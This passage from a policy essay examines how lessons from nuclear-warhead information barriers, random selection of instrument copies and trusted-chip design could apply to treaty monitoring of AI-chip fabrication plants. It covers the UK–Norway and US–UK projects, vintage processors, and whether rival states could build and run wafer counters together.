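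| Rigged copies | Chance of using a rigged copy | Chance that the three examined are then all honest | Chance that the host succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 24% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 12% | 6% |

The host does best by rigging two copies. It would succeed about 13 percent of the time and be caught 53 percent of the time. In the remaining third of cases, both would end up among the spares, where they could still cause trouble later.

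If the host rigs only one of n copies, its chance of getting that copy into use undetected is 1/n, however many of the others the inspectors examine. This is because if they pick the rigged copy for use, all the copies left to examine are clean. With ten copies, examining all nine others would still leave the host a 10 percent chance, and only adding more copies can reduce it.

More copies don't help much by themselves, though. With 20 copies and three examinations, the host's best strategy is to rig five, which succeeds about 12 percent of the time. With six examinations, its best chance falls to about 7 percent.

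These odds also depend on how well the examinations detect rigging. With ten copies and three examinations, if each examination missed rigging half the time, the host would do best to rig five copies and would succeed about 23 percent of the time. A flaw hidden in a microchip could be even harder to find, and if every copy had it, random selection would offer no protection.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron add that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to do it in practice is not well understood. Building ten copies would be expensive for a neutron counter the size of AVNG's, but might not be for a small optical wafer counter.

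### The UK–Norway barrier

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the two teams had to design the whole instrument without discussing anything secret. Rival chipmaking states could similarly develop a wafer counter together, using blank wafers in a research cleanroom.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe two prototypes of one joint design. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one, and two Norwegian institutes built the other. Each had a germanium detector and a lightweight, battery-powered electronic unit made from standard commercial parts. A green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted its data.

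The modular design made authentication easier. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then check the one it had removed. After a measurement, they could potentially examine every module except the one that processed the data, which confines the problem of last access to that module.

The first field test came in June 2009, during an exercise in Norway in which the two countries swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and British inspectors from the fictional Luvania watched it dismantle a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt-60. NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) reports that the inspectors used the barrier four times and that it confirmed the cobalt each time. These results show that the barrier worked in the field, but not whether it would have rejected a fake. The host supplied all the equipment in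 the high-security area, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it.

A second exercise, at a British weapons site in December 2010, included a trial of random selection. Norwegian inspectors wanted to test the seals their British hosts had supplied. They chose two sets at random, took one away and destroyed it in analysis. The hosts carried the other set to the container in a clear plastic bag that the inspectors were supposed to keep in view. According to NORSAR, both sides lost sight of the seals at times on the way.

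The lapse is understandable, because the inspectors had to change clothes, pass through checkpoints and work within a 75-minute limit. But a dishonest host could have swapped the seals during one of the gaps, making the selection worthless. Fab inspectors would face similar distractions, since cleanrooms also require special clothing and restrict what visitors may carry.

The prototypes in the 2009 exercise could recognise only cobalt. By 2015 the barrier could detect plutonium and check whether its share of plutonium-239 exceeded an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes 2012 tests on plutonium samples of several hundred grams, with various isotopic ratios, at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The teams then revised the analysis to make it more accurate and tested it on internationally recognised standard samples in 2014. They used the results to estimate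 how often the barrier would be wrong in a laboratory, though their paper gives no figures.

The teams also wrote the software twice, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in the programming language Ada, which is fairly easy to read, but an inspector checking it would also have to trust the compiler that converts it into machine code. The other was in assembly language, which is harder to read but much closer to the code that the machine runs.

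Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the barrier is a research tool and that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. After the project published its algorithm, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, reanalysed plutonium data from the barrier's development. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the barrier fitted gamma-ray peaks, and they concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied how other radioactive sources might spoil its results.

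In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021), Syed, Hustveit and colleagues applied the algorithm to measurements of used reactor fuel. The results agreed well with those from an established program, apart from some discrepancies caused by other radioactive materials and by differences in the parts of the spectrum analysed.

These papers are good evidence for open design, because researchers could look for faults only after the project had published its method. They also show the limits of joint development. Two national teams worked on the barrier for years and still missed weaknesses in its analysis, perhaps because people who design something together can come to share assumptions.

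### The US–UK portal monitor

Their own exercises led American and British laboratories to develop equipment jointly. NNSA reports that participants at a 2009 workshop found several authentication technologies less useful than they had expected, and that different communities meant different things by "authentication". After a large dismantlement exercise in 2011, the two countries decided to build an instrument together. They began the Portal Monitor for Arms Control in 2013.

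A portal monitor detects radioactive material that passes through a doorway or gate. This one had to detect small quantities of plutonium or uranium, meet a nuclear weapons plant's safety and security rules, and allow authentication. The project was also meant to show whether both sides could maintain confidence in an instrument from design through daily use. A fab monitor would need to keep both sides' confidence in the same way.

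The plan was to demonstrate the first version in a nuclear weapons facility and then consider later versions. The project shows that the two governments took joint development seriously, but they do not appear to have published any results, so it doesn't show that joint development worked.

Jennings, Alcorn and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced Portal Monitoring for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, were still discussing what such monitors might do. They say that past research used detectors that only counted radiation, which were easier to certify but could not identify materials with much confidence. They consider adding scales and more advanced neutron analysis to distinguish treaty items from other radioactive sources, though these additions would need extra protection against information leaks and tampering. A fab would face the same choice between a light beam that only counts wafer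 carriers and a camera that could also read their labels.

### Keeping fab monitors running

The six steps suit an instrument that inspectors use for a single visit, but monitors in a fab would have to run for years, many of them at once. The fab procedures and figures below are untested illustrations.

Suppose a fab has 20 lithography machines and needs a monitor on each. The parties build 30 monitors, and the monitoring party chooses 20 to install, 6 to examine and 4 to keep as spares. If the host has rigged one monitor, the chance that it ends up on a machine is 67 percent. In the original procedure, the inspectors would use only one of the 30 copies, so the chance of using the rigged one would be about 3 percent.

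A single rigged monitor could hide a violation. If the fab finishes 20,000 wafers a month, each wafer needs 80 exposures and the machines share the work equally, a monitor that missed a tenth of one machine's exposures would hide the equivalent of about 100 wafers a month. Over a year that is 1,200 wafers, more than three times the 333 needed for Baker's smaller violation. Rigging more monitors would increase the risk of being caught. The chance that none of the six examined copies was rigged would be about 30 percent with five rigged monitors and 7 percent with ten.

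Each side would put its own seal on the store of spare monitors, so that neither could open it alone without leaving signs. When a monitor failed, the monitoring party would choose a spare at random. Every replacement gives a rigged copy another chance to enter service. If one copy in a batch of ten is rigged and a single monitoring position uses four copies from that batch over the years, there is a 40 percent chance that it uses the rigged one at some point.

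Spares would also run out. If each of the 20 monitors had a 10 percent chance of failing in a year, four spares would have about a 96 percent chance of lasting one year and about a 63 percent chance of lasting two. The parties would then need a new batch, with another round of certification, selection and examination. They should probably order it before the old one runs out, because a host in a hurry to restart monitoring would have an excuse to skip steps.

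Letting the inspectors examine monitors after they come out of service would help more than adding spares. The host would probably refuse to allow this for a warhead instrument, but a counter that had recorded only passing carriers would hold much less sensitive information. As with the UK–Norway barrier, the host could keep the data module and release the rest. Inspectors might then find rigging that went undetected in the original selection, although the undeclared chips would already exist and malicious software might have erased itself.

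**Joint maintenance.** Technicians from both sides would need to be present whenever anyone opened a monitor. Replacing a whole module would be safer than repairing it on the spot, because a technician could tamper with the circuitry within minutes during a repair. The parties could choose the new module at random from the sealed spares and put the old one under joint seal until they agreed what to do with it.

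The running total complicates this, because it has to survive the repair. One solution would be to keep it on a separate memory card, encrypted under two keys as in CIVET. Technicians could then replace the other electronics without losing or revealing the total.

The parties could also use the host's own sensors. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues describe the Enhanced Data Authentication System, which gives safeguards inspectors a copy of the data from a plant operator's own instruments. A fab's engineers could then maintain their sensors as usual, and the inspectors would have less equipment to maintain. But the copy would need to go straight into an information barrier, since it could contain process data. The inspectors would still need independent evidence that the host's sensor was accurate.

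A fab monitor would need new software if engineers found a fault or the lithography machine's own software changed. Even a small update could introduce a leak or a false count, so both sides would have to approve the software again. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* proposes a chip with circuits that users can reconfigure, which would have fewer unnecessary functions than an ordinary processor. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a related design in which the hardware and its built-in software are supplied separately.

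A monitor that accepts updates easily might also accept a malicious one. To avoid this, the parties could store the program on chips that the monitor can't rewrite, as at Los Alamos. They could then issue each update on a new chip and apply the six steps to the chips alone. Because memory chips are cheap, they could make 100 for a single gate monitor, use one and examine 20. The host would do best to rig four, which would give it about a 2 percent chance of getting a rigged chip into use undetected. The parties would have to guard the chosen chip closely, since memory chips are easy to swap.

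Functional tests are hard to arrange for a warhead instrument because the test objects contain kilograms of plutonium and the host usually knows which one is in the instrument. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron suggest a generator that imitates the detectors' signals, which would test everything except the detectors themselves. They knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host could allow. AVNG's open mode was a partial answer. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that AVNG's measuring computer received no information about which mode was in use.

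A fab test would be much easier, because carriers of blank wafers contain no secrets. The inspectors could send one past a counter as often as they liked and compare the totals. If the monitor were rigged to ignore one carrier in 50 at random, 150 passes would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. This would test the sensor as well as the electronics. It would not catch a monitor that undercounted only when the host gave a secret signal, such as a particular mark on a carrier. To find that, the inspectors would have to examine the copies, or count real production by hand for a few hours without warning.

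**When a monitor fails.** The Los Alamos instrument could shut down at almost any fault because its operators could repeat the measurement, but wafers keep moving while a fab monitor is down. Under a repair rule like the one at Votkinsk, a gate counter that stayed broken for half a day could miss roughly as many wafers as Baker's smaller violation requires. MacArthur and colleagues say both sides care equally about reliability, but a host that wanted to cheat would welcome breakdowns and might cause them.

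When a machine's monitor fails, it might be better to assume that the machine ran at full speed during the outage than to stop production. If the machine can expose 330 wafers an hour but normally averages 110, the barrier would count three times its usual production against the host for that period, which would give the host a good reason to get the monitor repaired quickly. Stopping production at every fault would be unacceptable to the host, and it would let the monitoring party halt the fab by supplying unreliable parts.

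The treaty would have to excuse failures that were the monitoring party's fault, and the two sides might disagree about the cause. A second counter of a different design would reduce these disputes, since the same defect would be less likely to stop both counters. The parties could also agree in advance that a certain number of failures in a year would trigger a count of every wafer in the building.

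## Trusting the monitor's own chips and software

Random selection can't protect inspectors from a flawed microchip that every copy of a monitor contains. Under most treaties, the parties could buy chips from a company with no stake in the outcome. Under a treaty on AI chips, the host might own the fab that made the monitor's processor, and the company that designed the processor might be based in the monitoring party's country.

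Glaser, who helped devise the bubble-detector protocol, says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a weapon's owner who also builds the inspectors' instrument and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Altered chips can be very hard to detect. According to the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019), a few malicious transistors could in principle undermine a device, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues wrote in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023) that nobody had reported a maliciously altered chip in real-world use. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because such a chip could easily escape notice.

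### Open designs and joint designs

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states could come to trust a security device attached to AI chips. A "guarantee processor" in a protective enclosure would check how the owner used the AI chip and sign statements about that use. The states could adapt an existing security chip, but Aarne and Petrie expect commercial designs to fall short, because companies rush them to market and build them to resist less determined attackers. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes the design of a security chip, would let the states examine everything.

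Reviewers could still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. They suggest an international review in which someone has to justify every design choice. If a suspicious state still objected, the parties could design a new chip together, and any choice that nobody could justify would stand out. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need joint design most, because engineers can often prove mathematically that a circuit or program is correct but can't easily prove this for a physical barrier.

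A wafer counter would be much easier to review than a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip, which would take a fast modern processor. A wafer counter only has to add one whenever a wafer or carrier passes. A lithography machine that handles 330 wafers an hour exposes one about every 11 seconds. A 22-stage binary counter can count to about 4.2 million, which is more wafers than that machine could expose in a year. Engineers could build the counter from several hundred transistors, and each side could check the whole circuit diagram.

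However, a sound diagram doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) separates the assumption that a chip's design is secure from the assumption that the manufacturer made the chip to that design. Open review and joint design address only the first assumption. Britain and Norway, for example, designed their information barrier together, but it processed its data on a commercial microcontroller, the ATmega2560.

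Software has a similar problem. Many processors will start only programs that carry the manufacturer's digital signature, and some can sign a statement identifying the program they are running. The parties could require both governments to sign the monitor's program. But the processor's circuits check those signatures, and Bellemare notes that users must also trust that the manufacturer doesn't know the key used to sign the statements. Inspectors who distrust a chip therefore have little reason to believe its report about its own software. They would do better to keep the program on a removable card, as in CIVET, and read it with their own equipment.

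### One processor from each bloc

Aarne and Petrie's third option requires less co-operation. Each bloc designs and makes its own processor to the same specification, and all data pass through both. If the outputs don't match, the device locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost, which they think buyers could tolerate. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs wouldn't collude.

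Suppose 800 carriers of finished wafers leave a fab in a month and the host has rigged its processor to report 784. The inspectors' processor reports 800, and the mismatch exposes the fraud. The same comparison protects the host if the inspectors rig their processor to report too many.

Both processors could still agree on a false total if they received the same false signal from one rigged sensor. With two sensors, the parties might have to tolerate small differences between the readings. An allowance of just one 25-wafer carrier a month could let a host hide 300 wafers a year, close to the 333 needed for the smaller violation in Baker's cost estimate. Both processors could also contain the same flaw if the two blocs bought part of their designs from the same outside supplier.

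Locking the device suits an AI chip because its owner loses the use of it, but a fab counter that locked would stop counting, which a dishonest host would want. It would be better for the counter to keep both totals and raise an alarm. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single compromised processor could also be used for sabotage. In a fab, the monitoring party might use one to cause mismatches and cast suspicion on the host. The blank-carrier test could show which processor miscounts, although a processor that miscounts only rarely might pass.

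Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors and accepting whatever answer two of them agree on. This works well against accidental faults, but two rival blocs would have to find a neutral supplier for the third processor. If either bloc supplied it, that bloc would control the majority.

Comparing the two processors' counts does not protect against leaks. A false count goes undetected only if both processors are wrong in the same way, but one processor can leak secrets by itself while reporting the correct count. The host can trust its own processor not to leak, so the risk comes from the inspectors' processor, which is added so that inspectors can trust the count.

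An isolating output stage, a simple circuit like the data barrier in the Los Alamos instrument, would reduce that risk. It would accept one answer from each processor, compare the two answers, and show an agreed result at a fixed time and in a fixed format. The processors would have no other connection to the display, so neither could add data to a report or send a signal by delaying it.

Suppose the monitor shows once a month whether production is consistent with the declaration. A rigged processor can't change the displayed answer unless the other processor gives the same answer, so it can only choose whether to cause a mismatch. That choice can leak at most one bit a month, or 12 bits a year. In theory, that is enough to reveal a fab's yield to the nearest percent, which takes seven bits, but every mismatch would start an investigation.

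Earlier instruments separated their electronics in a similar way, as TRIS did with its red and black processors. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a later American instrument that handled its measurements on a Windows XP computer but used a small 8-bit microcontroller with custom software as its barrier.

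The output stage would not stop radio signals or other unintended emissions, so the monitor would still need shielding. The host would also want to keep or destroy the inspectors' processor after use, because it might have stored process data. Whoever built the output stage could rig it to show a false result, so both sides would need to be able to inspect it completely. Aarne and Petrie likewise say that the mechanism that compares the processors would need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They leave out the details of connecting the processors.

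### A processor old enough to trust

Kütt and Glaser argue that most designers of information barriers have praised simplicity without achieving it. They list the electronics in many of the instruments, including these:

| Instrument | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186 and a programmable chip | 6–25 MHz | None, only custom software |
| Los Alamos six-attribute system | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
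| TRIS, second version | AMD 586 and a programmable chip | 133 MHz | DOS |
| UK–Norway barrier | ATmega2560 | 16 MHz | None, only custom software |
| Kütt and Glaser's prototype | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | The Apple IIe's built-in software |

The 6502, a 1970s microprocessor with 4,237 transistors, powered early home computers and game consoles. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other microprocessor may be better understood at the level of its circuitry.

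They give two reasons to trust such a chip. It has so little computing power that hiding extra functions in its software would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that a manufacturer in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system that nobody would design for another 40 years. Both parties should find the second reason equally convincing, because neither could have planned so far ahead.

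To show that the 6502 was powerful enough, Kütt and Glaser put two custom circuit cards into an Apple IIe and connected a sodium iodide detector. The computer sorted 262,144 gamma rays by energy, grouped them into 12 broad bands and compared the result with a template, much as TRIS does. At a typical count rate, this takes two to three minutes. The software needs less than 1,500 bytes of extra memory and occupies about 4,000 bytes, so a reviewer could realistically read all of it.

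The reference item was a cobalt-60 source, and the fake was the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. This is good evidence that a 1 MHz processor can do template matching. The test used no plutonium or uranium, so it provides little evidence of how well the system would detect a carefully made fake warhead.

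The prototype also had some parts that were not vintage. One card used a ready-made high-voltage module, and the other used a commercial chip to turn the detector's pulses into numbers. Inspectors would have to trust that chip as well, because a false number from it would produce a false result even if the processor worked correctly.

They would also need to know that each chip labelled as a 6502 was one. A manufacturer still makes the 6502, so even a genuine chip might be new, which would weaken the argument from age. Kütt and Glaser planned to compare chips with the known design using high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or to confirm their age or origin directly. They also considered storing the program on punched cards, which people can check by eye.

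A fab counter would need even less computing power than the warhead prototype. At 1 MHz, a 6502 has about 11 million clock cycles between exposures on the lithography machine in the earlier example. The 6502 would struggle with the zero-knowledge proofs proposed for production records, but a modern computer could produce them from totals that had passed the output stage. If that computer received only agreed totals, it would have no process data to leak. It could still misreport the totals, so during visits inspectors would want to compare its reports with a simple display on the counter.

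### Overseeing production and taking chips apart

Aarne and Petrie also propose supervising the production of guarantee processors. The factory's machines could make only the approved design, and an international body would have to authorise any change. Representatives of each major bloc would be on site, and cameras would run continuously. The chips would go to randomly chosen testing facilities run by someone other than the manufacturer, then travel in tamper-evident packaging. Buyers would receive random assortments of finished devices, so nobody could arrange to get a compromised batch.

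Aarne and Petrie conclude that defeating all of these layers appears extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips. That seems reasonable for a factory that has accepted all this supervision, but nobody has tried the full scheme. Using it for fab monitors is also circular, because it puts foreign staff and cameras inside a chip fab, which is the kind of access that an information barrier is meant to limit. The parties could avoid this by making the monitor's chips in an old fab with few secrets left, since a counter doesn't need an advanced process.

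As a final check, Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000 and imaging some of those chips in great detail. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

This rate would be nearly useless for fab monitors, because there are so few of them. Suppose that 20 monitors need one processor each and the parties buy 1,000 processors for the purpose. The host's chance of getting at least one altered processor into use without detection is:

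P(none among those examined) − P(none among those examined or installed)

Here "none" means no altered chips. If the inspectors examine one chip, the host does best by altering about 140, and it succeeds about 82 percent of the time. If they examine 100, the host does best by altering eight or nine, and it succeeds about 7 percent of the time. Destroying 100 cheap processors would cost very little compared with almost any other part of the treaty.

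These figures assume that an examination always finds an alteration, which is more plausible for chips with large features than for chips with small ones. In budget papers for fiscal 2018, the U.S. Department of Defense listed analysing chips with features below 45 nanometres, and the time this takes, among its challenges. Laboratories have probably improved since then, but the 6502's features are much larger, at about 8,000 nanometres across.

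### Buying from a maker you don't trust

On 25 August 2026, NSA released two reports about deliberate threats to custom chips. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists both alongside its earlier reports on programmable chips. One catalogues 18 categories of threat, including compromised design software and circuit blocks from other companies, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The other recommends protections for the lowest of three levels of assurance. NSA has not yet published the custom-chip reports for the two higher levels, which might suit a treaty monitor better.

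The American approach starts with trusted suppliers. According to a summary by Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, military programmes must use suppliers accredited by the US government unless they request a waiver, and should then add their own checks on any work done elsewhere. Two rivals can't start this way, because Beijing would suspect a supplier accredited in Washington. The US guidance also excludes firmware and software and generally treats confidentiality as a separate subject, so it is more relevant to inspectors who fear an altered chip than to a host that fears a leak.

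Programmable chips offer some protection because the buyer decides what circuit they will contain, often long after they ship. Petrie and Aarne add that the chips' regular structure might make them easier to check, and that a buyer can arrange the same logic in different ways, which would make many kinds of alteration impractical. However, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics FPGA LoA1 Best Practices* addresses attackers who use public technology, a single point of access and very little money. A state whose own industry made the chip would have far better technology, access and funding.

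Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025), in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*, found no feasible way for ordinary users to check a programmable chip independently, and concluded that no single method is enough. Many techniques need the manufacturer's help, a trusted reference or a specialised laboratory. One recent technique reads the state of a chip's transistors with a laser, but it requires first removing the chip from its circuit board and often opening its package. Destructive examination can determine whether a chip is clean, but it is too slow and expensive for large-scale use.

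Governments have better laboratories than ordinary users, and they would need to examine only hundreds of monitor chips, not millions. But a government that takes a chip apart can't then install it. None of this work gives a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer a proven way to confirm that a particular modern chip is unaltered and still use it afterward.

For a fab counter, the parties might not need one. Each could supply its own processor and sensor, and they could build the output stage from parts large enough for both to inspect. A sensor could be as simple as a lamp, a light detector and a relay that closes when a carrier blocks the beam. A rigged processor connected to such a sensor could reveal when carriers passed, and therefore when the fab was running, but nothing about the recipe. Nobody has built this counter. If a monitor had to read a lithography machine's logs, a rigged processor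 could leak much more.

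## Whether the nuclear experience carries over to fabs

The United States once measured a real warhead component behind an information barrier while Russian officials watched. The case for doing something similar in a chip fab rests on five premises:

1. An instrument can report an agreed fact without revealing the secret behind it.
2. Rival states can agree on what it should report and what access it needs.
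3. They can build the instrument together.
4. They can finish it soon enough to matter.
5. A working fab can tolerate the monitoring.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and the chances were independent (both illustrative assumptions), the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Separating the fact from the secret

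New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, protected secrets during inspections with very little technology. Inspectors had to count the re-entry vehicles on a missile, which are the shells that carry its warheads. According to Baker, the host opened the front of the missile but put soft covers over the objects inside, so the inspectors could count them without learning their technical characteristics.

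Packaged chips are similar, because an inspector can count them without seeing their circuits. But if a monitor reports several totals, inspectors can combine them to work out secrets such as the number of exposures per wafer. The host's best response is to report one total, such as the number of packaged chips, and keep the others behind a barrier. That makes the premise plausible for a short list of outputs, but this approach relies on a kind of device that arms control treaties have hardly used.

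No treaty in force appears to have used an information barrier on warheads. Baker finds that on-site inspections under the American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia mostly involved simple measurements. States have tested barriers outside treaties, and NNSA describes its 15 years of work with Britain as preparation for potential future agreements. The tests are good evidence that a barrier can protect a secret for a few days while foreign visitors are present, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for years under a treaty.

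### Getting rivals to agree

Britain and the United States rehearsed the negotiations over access in four exercises at working weapons plants:

| Exercise | Scenario | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Burghfield, 2002 | American visitors tour a British plant while the two sides negotiate a dismantlement agreement | A host can admit foreign visitors and still protect its secrets |
| Pantex, 2006 | Visitors plan how to verify that an American plant has removed 200 "Pit X" cores from warheads and put them in monitored storage | Controlled access is possible in principle, but this much access would expose classified information |
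| Burghfield, 2008 | Inspectors spend two weeks following the dismantlement of a uranium-based warhead and a plutonium-based one | Teams should write down procedures beforehand and brief each other carefully between shifts |
| Burghfield, 2011 | Two fictional states negotiate an agreement, then dismantle a realistic mock-up containing real fissile material | The host's certification of equipment conflicts with the inspectors' authentication of it |

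In the first exercise, the visitors' instructions included looking for mistakes by their hosts, and NNSA says that minor issues escalated into mistrust before the teams began to compromise. By 2006 both sides had experienced negotiators, and the hosts accepted the visitors' plans for chain of custody and authentication "in principle". Practice seems to have helped, but agreement in principle may not be a firm commitment. In the UK–Norway exercise, according to Cliff and colleagues, the hosts deliberately described concessions as agreements in principle so that they could back out later.

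The conflict in 2011 was the familiar one over who has the equipment last. Close allies had planned and negotiated for 18 months before the exercise, and they still did not resolve it.

One objection to applying this experience to fabs is that these allies' 1958 agreement on sharing nuclear secrets would have covered whatever leaked if a method failed. The United States and China have no such agreement, so a failed barrier in a Chinese fab could irreversibly expose a trade secret to American companies.

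The United States and Russia, though rivals, still agreed on what AVNG should report, and Britain and Norway practised on cobalt in place of weapons material. Rival chipmakers could practise in an old fab, where a leak would do little harm because the process no longer has much commercial value.

Fab owners would still be somewhat suspicious of inspectors. In the UK–Norway exercise, the inspectors asked to measure the mock bomb outside its container, saying this would strengthen the chain of custody. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused, and the inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape. A fab owner has reason to expect the same from a competitor's government, since inspectors tried it even in a friendly exercise.

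Commercial interests also shaped the nuclear negotiations. Baker reports that states worried more about monitoring in the parts of the supply chain where they led. Major uranium producers opposed inspections of mining and ore processing, and Japan pressed for especially strict secrecy rules for inspectors. If fab monitoring follows this pattern, the strongest resistance would come from the places with the best fabs and toolmakers. Nuclear-armed states eased similar fears by volunteering their own commercial nuclear plants for inspection, and the United States could do the same with its fabs.

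The IAEA's record on confidentiality might also reassure fab owners. Its agreements require it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets, in the words of a protocol with Britain published by the UK government (2024). Baker quotes a 1998 report in which the IAEA found no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970, and no complaint from any government. The agency was judging itself, and leaks might have gone undetected, but decades without a complaint is still fairly impressive.

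### When agreement breaks down

Agreement also has to last. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the United States and Russia suspended on-site inspections under New START in 2020 because of COVID-19. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the United States never responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally. The broadcaster RFE/RL notes that the two countries now have no binding limits, inspections or verification regime.

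Inspectors were therefore absent for at least the last five years of the treaty. A fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month (an illustrative figure) would make 1.2 million wafers in five years. An unattended counter could have kept running through the pandemic, which is a point in favour of instruments over visits, but it would have kept running through the political break only if the host had left it switched on.

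China and the United States have even less shared experience with arms control. They last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The same dispute could easily interrupt an agreement about chips, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones.

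On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. This is mildly encouraging, but it is far short of an agreement to let inspectors into a fab.

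### Building it together, in time

Luke concludes from AVNG that "antagonistic, adversarial parties" can design a measurement system together, though it takes a great deal of work. The American and Russian experts met twice a year early on, held monthly conference calls and emailed each other freely. They discussed everything from statistics to engineering details, and Luke still thinks they should have communicated more. The trust they needed was modest. Both sides had to want the instrument to exist and be used.

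American and Chinese engineers would need a similar channel. Export rules that restrict what American companies may supply to Chinese fabs could hinder it, because discussing in detail how to monitor a lithography tool might also help someone improve the tool. The two governments would probably have to agree on an exemption before the engineers could do much.

Luke thinks the problem must be narrow, because designing a general measurement system is too large a task for states to do together. AVNG's three attributes provided a narrow problem. Monitoring a whole fab is too broad, but counting the carriers of finished wafers that leave a particular gate is much closer to what AVNG did. However, a gate counter leaves the other routes to hidden production open.

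"Building together" may also mean less than it seems to. Luke expects the host to supply the equipment even under joint development, because it must meet the host's safety, health and security rules. Fab owners could likewise insist on supplying the equipment to meet their cleanliness rules. The Americans' main assurance about AVNG was that both sides would measure known plutonium samples with it. Luke says this gave some confidence but was not ideal, and that how far authentication should go is an open research question.

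Nuclear verification has developed slowly. AVNG took more than seven years, partly because of staff turnover. Reform was slow even after inspectors learned in 1991 that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting. Baker's history shows that states then supported stronger inspections, but the IAEA did not publish its model agreement for them until 1997, and each state still had to ratify its own version.

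A wafer counter should take less time than AVNG did, because it is simpler to build and test. The parties could also begin with measures that need no new instrument. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance about AI data centres with relatively little preparation, while hardware methods will probably remain easy to evade until research advances. Fab employees could also report violations, although a state determined to cheat could punish them for it.

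These differences make the time premise reasonable for a simple counter, especially if work begins before a treaty takes effect. The premise is much less plausible for a monitor that reads tool logs, compares products and produces cryptographic proofs.

### Monitoring a plant that keeps running

The most important practical difference between the two cases may be that a warhead can be left in its container until an inspector arrives, while a fab runs day and night and its owner loses money whenever it stops.

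Even the nuclear exercises strained their hosts. NNSA says that safety and security procedures at weapons plants are "not amenable to change", so monitoring has to fit around them. In the UK–Norway exercise, the hosts didn't have enough people to both escort the inspectors and support the inspection. The inspectors were sometimes left alone and could take measurements unsupervised. An employee who knew nothing about the exercise also pulled on a sealed door, and the teams used imaginary camera footage to establish that this was innocent. A fab with thousands of employees would have many more of these incidents.

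A uranium enrichment plant is a better comparison. It feeds uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, called cascades, which gradually raise the share of uranium-235. The plant runs continuously, often as a commercial business, and its centrifuge design is a trade secret that could also help someone make nuclear weapons.

In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, Walker (2017) finds that disagreements between states, particularly over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach to inspecting gas centrifuge enrichment plants for more than a decade. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, gives a first-hand account of how states reached one. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology began a joint project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, to make inspections credible while protecting secrets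 and limiting the burden on operators.

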